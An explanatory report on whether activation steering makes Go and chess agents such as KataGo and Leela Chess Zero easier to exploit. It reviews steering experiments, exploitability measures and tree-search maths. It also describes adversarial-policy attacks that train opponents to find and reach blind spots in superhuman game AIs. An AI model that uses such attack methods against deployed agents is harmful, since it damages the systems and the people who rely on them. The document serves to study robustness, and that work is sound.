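# How opponents could exploit a steered Go or chess agent

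## Game-playing networks, activation edits and exploitability

The strongest Go and chess programs use neural networks to help choose their moves. A developer can change how such a program plays without retraining it by altering the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a position. This technique is called activation steering, and it leaves the network's weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. A suitable edit might make a chess program favour sharp attacks or a Go program choose quieter moves.

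Suppose a developer steers a strong Go agent toward a more aggressive style, and the agent still wins most games against its usual opponents. Can someone who studies the edited agent find positions it now misplays, reach them through legal moves, and win repeatedly? How much work would that take?

These programs learn mostly through self-play, playing games against themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that self-play tends to uncover easily found exploits and so trains the program to resist them. A network edited after training has not been through this process in its edited form, so it may be open to exploits that the original resists. This is an inference, and the effect may be small in practice, because an edit that leaves most moves unchanged may also leave most of the protection in place.

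### Inside an AlphaZero-style agent

Many strong programs, including the open-source Go program KataGo, follow the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. The network receives a position as a grid of numbers and processes it through a long stack of layers, the shared body. The body's output feeds two branches. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head estimates who will win. KataGo has several more heads, including one that predicts which player will own each point of the board, but they only speed up training and don't affect the choice of move.

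The agent can play straight from the policy head, but it normally runs Monte Carlo tree search first, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every step, the search chooses a move based on the policy head's rating and how well the move has scored so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it runs the network there, stores the result, and uses the value estimate to update every position on the path. After a set number of rounds, the agent usually plays the move that the search explored most.

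Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines before each move, and it greatly affects playing strength. Wang and colleagues estimated that, without search, the KataGo network they attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is well above the best humans. Search also supplies the training signal, since the policy head learns to imitate the search's outcome and the value head learns to predict the winner of the self-play game.

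This design matters for steering because both heads depend on the same body. A developer who edits a layer in the body to change which moves the agent prefers may also shift its estimates of who is winning, and the search uses both outputs at every position it examines. The size of this effect has to be measured experimentally.

### The basic edit

In its simplest form, steering adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer:

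h′ = h + a v

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer for the current position. The steering vector v is a list of the same length, computed beforehand. The strength a is a number that sets the size of the edit and, by its sign, the direction. The network computes its remaining layers from h′ instead of h.

In 2023 the researcher Alex Turner tried such vectors on a maze-solving agent, a network that moves a mouse toward a piece of cheese. To compute v, he ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If a layer had only two activations, with values (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, v would be (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries, and subtracting it from the layer's activations often made the agent almost completely ignore the cheese.

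A second vector, meant to attract the mouse to the top-right corner, had a minor effect in one maze at strength 0.5 and a strong effect at strength 1. At strength 20, the move probabilities no longer made sense. Subtracting the vector did almost nothing.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) obtains the vector v another way. It scores an agent's moves in a small batch of examples, computes the change in activations that would make each move more probable, and averages those changes, weighted by the scores. Values of the strength a are not directly comparable between layers, because some layers have much larger activations than others. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which steers the chess program Leela Chess Zero, therefore expresses a as a multiple of the layer's average activation size, from 0.25 to 1.5 in either direction. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does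 not add a vector but amplifies selected internal features of Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves.

When a and v stay the same from one position to the next, the edit adds a constant to the layer's output. The stored weights do not change, but the agent plays as a network with slightly different biases would. The steered agent therefore has a fixed policy, and the theory of exploiting fixed players applies to it unchanged.

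### Best response and exploitability

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games: whatever one side gains, the other loses. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and write u(π, σ) for the average score of an agent π against an opponent σ. A best response to π, written b(π), is a strategy that scores highest against that particular agent. The game value V\* is the score that results when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of π is then

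E(π) = V\* − u(π, b(π))

or in words, how much the agent loses, relative to perfect play, when it meets the opponent best suited to beating it. Nobody knows V\* for full-size Go or for chess, but this turns out not to matter. If the agent plays both colours equally often, the game value for one colour cancels against the game value for the other. What remains is the average score of the best response, which runs from 0 against a perfect agent to 1 against an agent that loses every game.

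Computing an exact best response would require going through the whole game, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly 10^170 decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) instead train an opponent to approximate one. They freeze the agent so that it becomes part of the opponent's environment. The opponent then faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem whose optimal solution is a best response. Their learner combines tree search with its own network, and queries the frozen agent's policy on that agent's turns in the search. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to agents for the video game Street Fighter, with a simpler learner. Training rarely reaches the true optimum, so a trained opponent's score is only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed attack does not show that the agent is safe.

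In Go and chess, exact exploitability does little to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Both games are deterministic and have perfect information. If an agent always plays the same move in the same position, and one line of play beats it when it is Black and another when it is White, an opponent can win every game by repeating those lines. The agent's exploitability is then 1, the same as that of an agent that resigns on its first move, even if it defeats every human professional. Some randomness in the agent's moves makes the result less clear-cut, but does not make the measure much more useful.

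Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. If the unedited agent's exploitability is already at or near the maximum, an edit can hardly raise it, however much it damages the agent's play. Asking whether steering raises exploitability in the strict sense would therefore nearly always produce the same uninformative answer.

### Attack cost

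A champion differs from an agent that always resigns in how hard it is for an opponent to find a winning line. Timbers and colleagues show this difference in Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. They compared a player that always folds with one that roughly approximates optimal play. The exact exploitabilities were almost the same, 1 and 1.01, but their learner found the second player harder to exploit.

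A more useful measure is therefore attack compute, which is the computation needed to train an adversary that beats a given victim at a stated rate when the victim uses a stated amount of search. The victim is the agent under attack, which plays by a fixed policy, and the adversary is an agent trained to beat that victim using only legal moves. The definition has to include the amount of search because it can greatly affect the computation needed. Wang and colleagues used 0.13 percent of KataGo's training computation to train an adversary that beat KataGo playing without search, and 14 percent to train one that also beat KataGo when it used enough search to be superhuman.

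The measure also requires the results to form a circle: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. Without this condition, a copy of KataGo trained for longer would count as an adversary, even though it would win by being a better Go player and would not be evidence of a particular weakness. The adversaries trained against KataGo easily meet the condition, since they lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

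The compute needed for an attack is a limited measure of exploitability, mainly because it depends on the attacker's method. Timbers and colleagues at first won between 20 and 40 percent of games against their AlphaZero agents. They then trained the adversary in stages, against a victim that examined 1 position per move, then 10, and so on up to 800, and reported win rates of around 90 percent. (Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90 percent against a victim without search and 65 percent at 800 visits.) The compute used in any one attack is therefore an upper limit on what a cleverer attacker would need. To find out whether an edit makes an agent easier to beat, an experimenter would have to attack the steered and unsteered versions with the same method and amount of compute, at equal search effort.

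### Fixed, strong and adaptive opponents

A claim that a steered agent "still plays well" can mean quite different things, depending on who sits across the board.

A fixed opponent does not change its policy in response to the agent it plays. Results against it show how the edit affects those particular games. If the edited agent systematically misjudges a class of positions, a fixed opponent will find this blind spot only by accident.

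A match against a strong general player gives a fair estimate of how much overall strength an edit has cost the agent. But that player has trained to beat opponents in general, not to find this agent's particular weaknesses, and strength in ordinary matches is a poor guide to those. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero for Go that differed in how the value head learned. The standard version won only 23.25 percent of its games against the other, but it was harder to exploit. An adversary trained against it won about 20 percent of the time, while an adversary trained against the stronger version won about 40 percent.

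An adaptive opponent learns from the agent it wants to beat, and how fast it learns depends on its access to that agent. Wang and colleagues assume gray-box access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the weights. For a steered agent, it also matters whether the attacker can run the network with the edit switched on. An attacker who has only the public, unedited network would be training against a similar network, and the attack might not work on the steered agent.

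### The experiment that is missing

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an adversary against a steered Go or chess agent. The closest work is by Poupart and colleagues. Their chess tests measure how much probability a steered network gives to the correct move in tactical puzzles, which they note reflects tactical preference, not playing strength. They also put steered agents into competitive matches in a football simulation, but the opposing teams were frozen policies that could not adapt. When an edit made one team pass far more often in self-play matches, its average goal difference fell from 0.20 to −0.40. The variation between matches was larger than that change, so it is unclear whether the edit did any harm.

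The evidence for Go and chess is therefore indirect and comes from three sources. Experiments that edit the activations of board-game networks measure how far the moves shift, but not how a determined opponent could exploit the shift. Attacks on KataGo and similar programs show how adversaries find blind spots and how much effort that takes, but the victims were unedited or retrained networks, and retraining changes a network more thoroughly than adding a constant at one layer does. Studies of tree search show when extra visits correct a network's mistakes and when the mistakes still affect the move chosen. Those mistakes come from training, and search might affect mistakes introduced by an edit differently.

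## How activation edits change the moves of chess and Go networks

Researchers have edited the activations of several chess and Go networks, from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, to small language models that often lose to a weak engine. Most of the edits changed the network's moves, and some improved them. The side effects are the most useful results for judging exploitability, because some edits made a network miss good moves or unintentionally altered parts of its internal representation of the board.

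### Steering Leela Chess Zero away from caution

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann and two colleagues, studies Leela's chess network, which has 15 layers, each with 768 activations for every square of the board. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations of earlier layers straight into the policy head and found thousands of puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the complete network chose another. In a set of 8,648 such puzzles, 87.3 percent involved a sacrifice, while the complete network chose a quiet move in 68.3 percent. They suspected that the last layers favour safe play too strongly, and used steering to test this.

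To build the steering vectors, they needed a number for how much the network favours a given aspect of play. They took these aspects from Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading chess engine, which scores positions with hand-written terms such as the safety of each king or the threats each side makes. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes the term, written Δc(m). They then averaged these changes, weighting each by the probability π(m) that the policy head gives the move:

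P = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

Suppose the network gives probability 0.7 to a move that improves its king's safety by 20 points and 0.3 to a move that reduces it by 10. Then P is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

The steering vector points along the gradient of P, the direction in which a small change in the activations raises P fastest. Sandmann and colleagues averaged this gradient over 10,000 positions from computer chess tournaments and over all 64 squares to get one vector of 768 numbers for each term and layer. They added this vector at every square, with the strength a given as a multiple of the layer's average activation size. At a = −0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector, which is a fairly large edit.

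Each edit was tested on 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. A puzzle counted as solved if the network's top move was right at every step of the winning line, or if its moves led to checkmate. Without steering, the network solved 88.6 percent. The best edit, at layer 13 (the second to last), reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats and raised the rate to 92.4 percent. The strength of the edit was chosen on half of the puzzles and the result measured on the other half, over 200 random splits, so the gain does not come from tuning the edit to the test puzzles. The threat vector also did much better than 50 random vectors put through the same procedure, so disturbing the layer in an arbitrary direction is not enough to explain the gain.

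An alternative explanation is that the vector simply makes the network play more captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues found some support for this, since Stockfish terms that marked captures and checks more strongly also tended to produce better steering vectors. But the threat vector worked considerably better than this relationship predicts.

The rise of about four points combines gains and losses. At a = −0.5, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved, about 1.5 percent of the original's successes. Steering toward attacks on the opposing king at layer 2 gave almost the same solve rate, 92.1 percent, but the network failed 186 puzzles that the original had solved. A developer who compared only solve rates would hardly notice the difference.

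The 129 lost puzzles are direct evidence that a steering vector can make a strong chess network misplay positions it used to solve. They would establish a blind spot only if the lost positions shared some feature that an opponent could bring about, and the count is not enough to determine whether they do.

The count may also understate the damage in normal play. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice or the start of a forcing sequence, which cautious play misses. Ordinary games also contain many positions where the right move is a quiet defence, and an edit that gives less weight to threats would presumably do worse in those. It is unclear whether an opponent could exploit this.

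No full games with the steered network are available to settle the matter. Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between the policies of different layers and let these policies play on Lichess, but all of those games used unsteered activations. The puzzle results describe only the policy head without tree search, and tree search can correct many of the network's errors. The results also don't show how the edit affects the value head, which depends on layer 13 too.

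### Amplifying features in Maia-2

Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves, also takes the players' rating band as input and imitates play at that level, including mistakes. For *Playing Dumb*, Difan Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating the weakest players but finds the best move when imitating stronger ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They wanted to know whether the network still holds the information behind the better move when it predicts the blunder, and whether an edit could make it use that information.

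Their edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations in a more readable form. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one tends to take part in many unrelated patterns. The autoencoder turns the 1,024 activations at one point in Maia-2 into 16,384 numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and the number of nonzero features, so it learns to describe each position with only a few active features. Some of these correspond to things a chess player would recognise.

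For each of 71 concepts, such as a threat to the piece on a particular square, Jiao and colleagues ranked the features by how well they separated positions with and without the concept. To steer, they multiplied between 1 and 20 of the top features by a factor between 2 and 20, rebuilt the activations, and replaced the originals in the second of Maia-2's two main blocks. A feature that is zero stays zero when multiplied, so the edit changes with the position, unlike a constant steering vector. If the choice of features also follows a fixed rule, the edited network is still a fixed policy.

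When Maia-2 imitated players rated below 1200, near the bottom of its range, the edit raised its accuracy in finding the best move from 14.4 to 42.7 percent. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3 percent. For players rated 1800 to 1999, the edit raised accuracy from 89.4 to 90.7 percent. Jiao and colleagues also measured blunders, but only at skill levels where the unedited network does not reliably find the best move. At those levels, the share of predictions that were blunders fell from 52.5 to 32.1 percent with the edit, and to 47.3 percent with random features.

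The test gave the edit advantages it would not have in a game. The researchers knew which concept mattered in each position and that the best move dealt with it, and they amplified the features for that concept. They also chose the number of features and the amplification factor separately for each concept and skill level. During a game, a steered agent would need a way to choose which features to amplify before every move, and a bad choice could cause new errors. The test could show few such errors in the low-skill predictions, because the weakest setting already blundered in every position.

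Another experiment in the same study suggests that a bad choice could make play worse. Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's output layer separately for each concept. On positions involving the concept each layer was trained for, this raised accuracy in the lowest skill band to 82.8 percent, far above what steering achieved. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers were less accurate than the original network in every skill band except the lowest. The experiment changed weights rather than activations, so activation edits may not have the same effect.

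### Edits to a chess language model

Some earlier work on chess edited language models instead of chess engines. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human games. Neither model received the rules or a picture of the board, but more than 99 percent of their moves were legal.

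To build a skill vector, Karvonen recorded the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. He added this vector to the models' activations, or subtracted it, throughout games against the lowest level of Stockfish 16, rated roughly 1300. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates in percent over 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win.

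| Model and start of the game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal position | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal position | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In normal games, adding the vector slightly improved the models' play, but subtracting it ruined their play. More than 98 percent of their moves were still legal, so an edit can turn a passable player into a very bad one without any obvious malfunction. The edited models were compared with the unedited ones, so it is unclear how much of the damage a random vector of the same size would have done.

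The improvement after random moves was probably large because the models learned to continue games in the style in which they began, and a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like the work of very weak players. A classifier that Karvonen had trained to predict player skill from the activations put 99.4 percent of these games in the weak group. Adding the skill vector seems to have undone part of this effect. The effect of an edit can therefore vary greatly between kinds of position. Its average effect in normal games is a poor guide to its effect in unusual ones, where an opponent would look for ways to exploit it.

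Karvonen also edited the model's activations to remove a single piece from its internal representation of the board. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the activations. He then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square from the activations. If the edit worked, the model's next moves would be legal on a board without the piece. For the larger model, the share of such moves rose from 40.5 to 92.0 percent.

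On the real board, where the piece was still present, the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from 99.9 to 85.4 percent. A successful edit should cause part of that fall, since the model now moved other pieces onto a square it treated as empty. But in at least one case, after Karvonen deleted a pawn, the probes also read the positions of the other pawns less clearly, which was not intended.

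Some vectors have no effect on the choice of move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a language model that chooses moves on boards with X and O as the two sides. The researchers computed the average difference between the model's activations when X was to move and when O was to move, then added multiples of it at six layers. The model never switched from one side's moves to the other's. Random vectors did disrupt its output at extreme strengths, so the edits were reaching the computation. A direction can therefore separate two kinds of position in the activations without controlling what the network does with them.

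### Copying activations between positions

Activation patching, a related technique, replaces some of a network's activations for one position with those it computed for another. Researchers use it to find which activations a decision depends on.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, applies patching to Leela Chess Zero. They slightly altered the boards of puzzles that the network solves, then copied activations from each altered board into the network's processing of the original, one square and one layer at a time. The square where the third move of the winning line would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.

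Patching has produced an even more concentrated effect in Go. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program separate from the similarly named chess engine, handles ladders. A ladder is a basic pattern in which the attacker repeatedly threatens a group of stones, driving it diagonally across the board until it hits the edge and dies. If the defender already has a stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes and the attacker has usually wasted the effort. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one.

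Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the network's processing of the boards without one. Each layer of Leela Zero has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 × 19 grid of activations. Copying a single channel across the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in all, produced 79.9 percent of the full change in the log probability of the ladder move. This corresponds to the move's probability falling from 39.7 to about 5.6 percent. The next most important channel produced 15.7 percent of the full change. After the single-channel edit, the policy head no longer favored continuing most of the ladders that it would normally have continued, although they still worked.

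The channel also responds to positions without ladders. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder from the board, the channel's activations stayed almost the same. A steering vector that acted on this channel would therefore also change activations in positions unrelated to ladders, though Du did not test what the network would do in those positions.

The activations copied in these patches came from a position chosen to mislead the network about one particular board, whereas a steering vector applies the same change in every position. The two studies show that a strong network's judgement can depend on a small number of activations, but they do not show how often a constant edit made for some other purpose would disrupt such a judgement.

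### Set positions and fixed opponents

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the positions and recorded the network's next moves, so no opponent could influence which positions arose. Karvonen's experiment used full games, but always against the same weak version of Stockfish.

The nearest equivalent for Go is a small, self-published study. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents on a 7 × 7 board and grouped each agent's activations into 64 clusters, which he calls concepts. He then trained a second policy whose only input is the current cluster's number. Replacing that number changed the chosen move in 69.4 percent of 2,500 trials. The high rate is not very surprising, since the policy has no other input. Replacing the number is also a much cruder change than adding a vector, because it makes the policy treat one kind of position entirely as another.

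Pravetz also measured how much each concept contributes to winning. Whenever a chosen concept came up, the agent played a random legal move instead of its own. Without the random moves, the agent won every game against GnuGo, a standard open-source Go program. One concept came up in 15.4 percent of positions, and random moves there cut the win rate to 51.8 percent. The most common concept came up in 33.0 percent of positions, but random moves there lowered the win rate only to 90.6 percent.

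A random move is a far worse error than most steering vectors would cause, so these figures are weak evidence of how much steering would weaken play. They show that the share of moves an edit changes is a poor measure of the damage, because frequent changes may be nearly harmless if they fall in unimportant positions, while rarer ones can lose half of the games.

Even the wins against GnuGo are weak evidence of good play, because a policy that ignored the board won 97.2 percent of its games against it. It arose when Pravetz tried to transfer a policy from one agent to another, which requires matching the concepts of the two agents. One simple matching method wrongly assigned all 64 concepts to a single one, so the resulting policy produced the same action in every position. The policy from his preferred matching method won 68.8 percent of its games. GnuGo kept losing to the fixed policy,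 though an opponent that could learn from its losses might have exploited such a predictable player. The fixed policy's success contradicts another result, which suggests that beating GnuGo takes some skill: a player who chose random legal moves won only 3.5 percent of games. All the tests used what was in practice the same opponent, since GnuGo's difficulty setting has no consistent effect on a board this small.

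## How search and play pass on an edit's errors

Because the policy head and the value head share the edited body, steering can distort the policy head, so that the search looks at the wrong moves first, or the value head, so that it misjudges the moves it does look at. Many edits probably do some of both, but extra search compensates for a distorted policy head much better than for a distorted value head.

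### The selection rule

To choose which move to follow at each position in the tree, AlphaZero and its successors use a formula called PUCT, which Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, set out in detail. The search gives every legal move the score

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

and follows the move with the highest score. Q is the average of the value estimates collected so far behind the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Good news for one player is bad news for the other, so the search flips the sign of an estimate at each step back up the tree. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy head gives it. N counts the visits to all moves in the position and n the visits to this particular move. The number c sets how much the second term counts relative to Q. Czech and colleagues start it at about 2.5 and let it grow slowly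 as visits accumulate.

The second term is large for moves to which the policy head assigns a high prior, and it shrinks as the search visits them. While the search visits other moves, a move's second term grows with √N, so the search eventually visits even a move with a tiny prior.

A move without visits has no Q yet, and programs substitute different values. In *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019), Czech and colleagues treat such a move as a loss, because a draw value of 0 made the search spread its visits too widely when the moves it had examined looked bad. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the choice of value can matter even in very long searches, because many moves deep in the tree always remain untried.

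### A good move with a low prior

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The policy head favours the first, whose value stays at 0.2 however often the search examines it. The second is better, but the search has not tried it yet. Let c be 1.5 and let unvisited moves start with a value of 0.

Without an edit, the better move has a prior of 0.30. After three visits to the favoured move, the scores are

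favoured move: 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.70 × √3 / 4 ≈ 0.65

better move: 0 + 1.5 × 0.30 × √3 / 1 ≈ 0.78

so the fourth visit goes to the better move. Now suppose that an edit cuts the better move's prior to 0.02 and raises the other to 0.98. After three visits the better move scores only 0.05, and it takes 123 visits for its score to pass that of the favoured move.

The agent plays the move with the most visits, so trying the better move once is not enough. If the positions behind the better move are worth 0.6, it becomes the most visited after 7 visits without the edit and after 247 with it. With the edit, an agent that searches 100 positions per move would never try the better move, and one that searches 200 would give it a much higher value than the favoured move but still play the favoured one.

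These figures depend on the details of the search and on the gap in value between the moves. If unvisited moves start as losses, at −1, the better move gets its first visit after 11 visits without the edit and after nearly 1,700 with it. If the better move is worth only 0.25, it needs about 570 visits to take the lead without the edit and about 3,300 with it. Search therefore corrects a bad prior more slowly when the right move is only slightly better than the alternatives, and a series of these small mistakes can still lose a game.

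### When the edit distorts the values as well

In the example so far, the edit only delays the right choice. Suppose it also lowers the value estimates for positions after the better move from 0.6 to 0.1. The search still tries the move after 123 visits, but the move now looks worse than the favoured one. It receives about 26 of the first 10,000 visits and about 295 of the first million, so its share falls from 0.26 to 0.03 percent. More search no longer helps, because the estimates that guide it are wrong.

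The search can still come to favor the better move if the estimates improve at deeper positions. Q is an average, so accurate estimates from those positions gradually outweigh a few bad ones near the top. Finished games need no estimate. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that Leela Chess Zero scores checkmates and draws by the rules. But the edited network also evaluates the deeper positions, and if it misjudges them in the same way, the average stays wrong. A move that looks bad also gets few visits, so the search is less likely to reach the depth where the error would show.

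An edit does harm through errors that affect some moves more than others. If it lowered every move's value by the same amount, the ranking of the visited moves would not change.

Whether search corrects an error depends mainly on the value head. If the edit makes the policy head give a good move too low a probability, search can still find the move with some extra computation, provided the value head evaluates the resulting positions well. But if the value head misjudges most of the positions search can reach after the move, search will misjudge the move too.

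Unedited networks already make errors of both kinds. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position in which Leela's policy head gave a losing move a probability of 50.4 percent, while the value head correctly gave the winning move a 90.3 percent chance of success. Search can correct the policy head's error once it tries the winning move. In another position, Leela searched more than a million positions without finding a forced checkmate. The conventional search used by most chess engines would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

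In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced checkmate after an even longer search of 60 million positions. It spent 92.5 percent of the search on one wrong move and 7.4 percent on the right one. The policy head had given these moves priors of 15.8 and 7.4 percent, a ratio of about two to one. PUCT divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors when the moves' value estimates are equal, so most of the imbalance must have come from differences in those estimates. The winning line requires a player who is already behind in material to sacrifice more, and the benefit becomes visible only when the search reaches the checkmate.

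Steering may also distort the search's predictions of the opponent's replies, because the same network makes them. Suppose a vector makes a chess network give less weight to countering threats. If the edit is on at every position, the search will also predict that the opponent neglects the agent's threats. A strong defensive reply would then get a low prior, and the search might not examine it until it had used most of its visits on an unsound attack. This follows from how the search works, but no experiment appears to have measured it in a steered agent.

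### How much search repairs in Leela

Sandmann and colleagues made the best measurements of this kind of repair by giving Leela, with its network unsteered, increasing amounts of search on chess puzzles. They used the 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favours the winning move but the complete network favours another, and counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the first move of the solution.

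They then repeated the test with a modified network. Its policy head took its input from the second-to-last layer, before most of the overriding happens, while its value head still used the complete network. They also ran both versions on 23,601 puzzles that the complete network solves without search. The complete network still solved nearly all of these at every search budget. The table gives the other results as percentages of puzzles solved.

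| Puzzles and source of the policy | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden puzzles, complete network | 0.0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Overridden puzzles, second-to-last layer | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Originally solved puzzles, second-to-last layer | 76.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Search recovered nearly all of the overridden solutions, but the complete network had to search 32 positions to do slightly better than the modified network did with 8. At 2,048 positions, the two networks did almost equally well.

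The recovery depended on the value head. In the overridden puzzles, it gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6 percent at the start, but 75.6 percent after the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues note that the search would have abandoned the move if the value head had rated that second position too low. This seems to have happened in a few cases. With the settings used to train Leela, the search chose the wrong move in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of those, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave the move few visits.

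The last row of the table is the closest available measurement of how much search reduces the errors from an edit that affects only the policy head. Taking the policy from an earlier layer made the network miss 23.3 percent of the puzzles it had solved. Searching just 8 positions reduced that to 1.4 percent.

Search would probably help a steered agent less, for several reasons. A vector added in the shared body also reaches the value head, which this modification did not change. The puzzles favoured search because each has one clearly winning move. In quiet positions the best move is often only slightly better than the next, and search would need many more visits to tell them apart. The complete network also still gave the right move a median probability of 15.9 percent in the overridden puzzles, far more than the 2 percent in the worked example. Search might still solve some of the puzzles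 that Leela failed because of steering, but it is unclear how many.

### From one move to a whole game

Even a small edit has many chances to change a game. If it alters the agent's choice in 2 percent of positions and the agent makes 40 moves per game, at least one move will differ in about 55 percent of games, assuming the changes are independent. Most of these changes may be harmless in themselves, but each leads to a different position, where the edit acts again, and later positions may be of a kind the unedited agent would have avoided.

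Networks tend to be less reliable in positions that were rare in training. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested this on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check AlphaZero's value estimates in every legal position. The estimates were worse in positions that came up rarely or never during training. In many cases, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The agent was unedited, and its network was very different from KataGo's or Leela's. Still, a steered agent with a new style will presumably reach unfamiliar positions more often, and it will evaluate them with a network that has both the edit and its ordinary errors.

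The opponent can also lead the agent into unfamiliar positions. In the fourth game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's search underestimated the importance of Lee's move 78. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this to the move being far outside the positions AlphaGo had learned from. Experts considered AlphaGo's next moves, from 79 to 87, poor, and it lost the game. A single game is weak evidence of how often one surprising move causes a run of errors like this.

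The crazyhouse program keeps the part of its search tree that follows from the moves actually played and starts its next search from there. If the opponent chooses a reply that the search hardly examined, there is little to keep. An edit that gives strong replies low priors would make this happen more often, and the agent would start its next search with less information just after the opponent had played a strong move.

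### Edits in tasks with several steps

Poupart and colleagues provide some direct evidence of how an edit acts over a series of decisions. Before their chess and football tests, they trained a small network to walk from a start square to a goal by an upper or a lower route, each four moves long. They built a steering vector from one demonstration of each route to make the network prefer the upper one. The vector raised the share of walks taking the upper route from 43 to 82 percent, and the average walk grew only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.51 moves.

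The probabilities in individual squares show where the extra moves came from. At the start, the edit worked as intended, raising the probability of moving up from 42 to 73 percent. On the next two squares, where the right move is sideways, it made almost no difference. On the last square before the goal, the probability of moving down, the right move, fell from 93 to 75 percent, while the probability of moving up, which is useless there, rose from 5 to 19 percent. The chance of completing the route without a wasted move after the first step, found by multiplying the probabilities along it, fell from about 75 to 59 percent.

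A constant vector that is right for the decision it was built for can therefore be wrong for a later one. The size of the side effect varied widely between squares, even in this tiny task, and the average length of a walk barely reflects it.

However, mistakes in this task are very easy to recover from. A wasted move uses up one step, and the network can try again from the same square. In chess or Go, a bad move may lose a piece or a group of stones for good. More importantly, the gridworld has no opponent trying to push the network toward the squares where the edit does most harm. The network reaches the last square because its own route leads there, and it would reach it just as often if the edit had no effect on that square.

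The football tests had opponents, but not adaptive ones. In one test, Poupart and colleagues built a vector from a team's matches against one opponent. Against that opponent, the team's average goal difference rose from −1.00 to 0.20, while in self-play it fell by 0.60. These changes were about as large as the variation between matches, so the result is only weak evidence that an edit can help against one opponent and hurt against another.

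In a board game, the opponent chooses half of the moves and so strongly influences which positions arise. Suppose an edit makes an agent lose a kind of position that it would otherwise win, and that this kind of position comes up in one out of 200 games against ordinary opponents. The edit then lowers the agent's win rate against them by half a percentage point, which a match of a few hundred games would be unlikely to reveal. If an opponent learns to reach such a position in half of the games, the same edit can lower the agent's win rate by up to 50 percentage points.

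## How an adaptive opponent finds a weakness

To exploit a blind spot, an opponent has to find it and then learn to reach positions that expose it. Wang and colleagues automated both steps in their attack on KataGo. They used the training method of AlphaZero-style programs, which learn by playing against themselves, but replaced one of the two players with a frozen copy of KataGo.

### Training against a frozen victim

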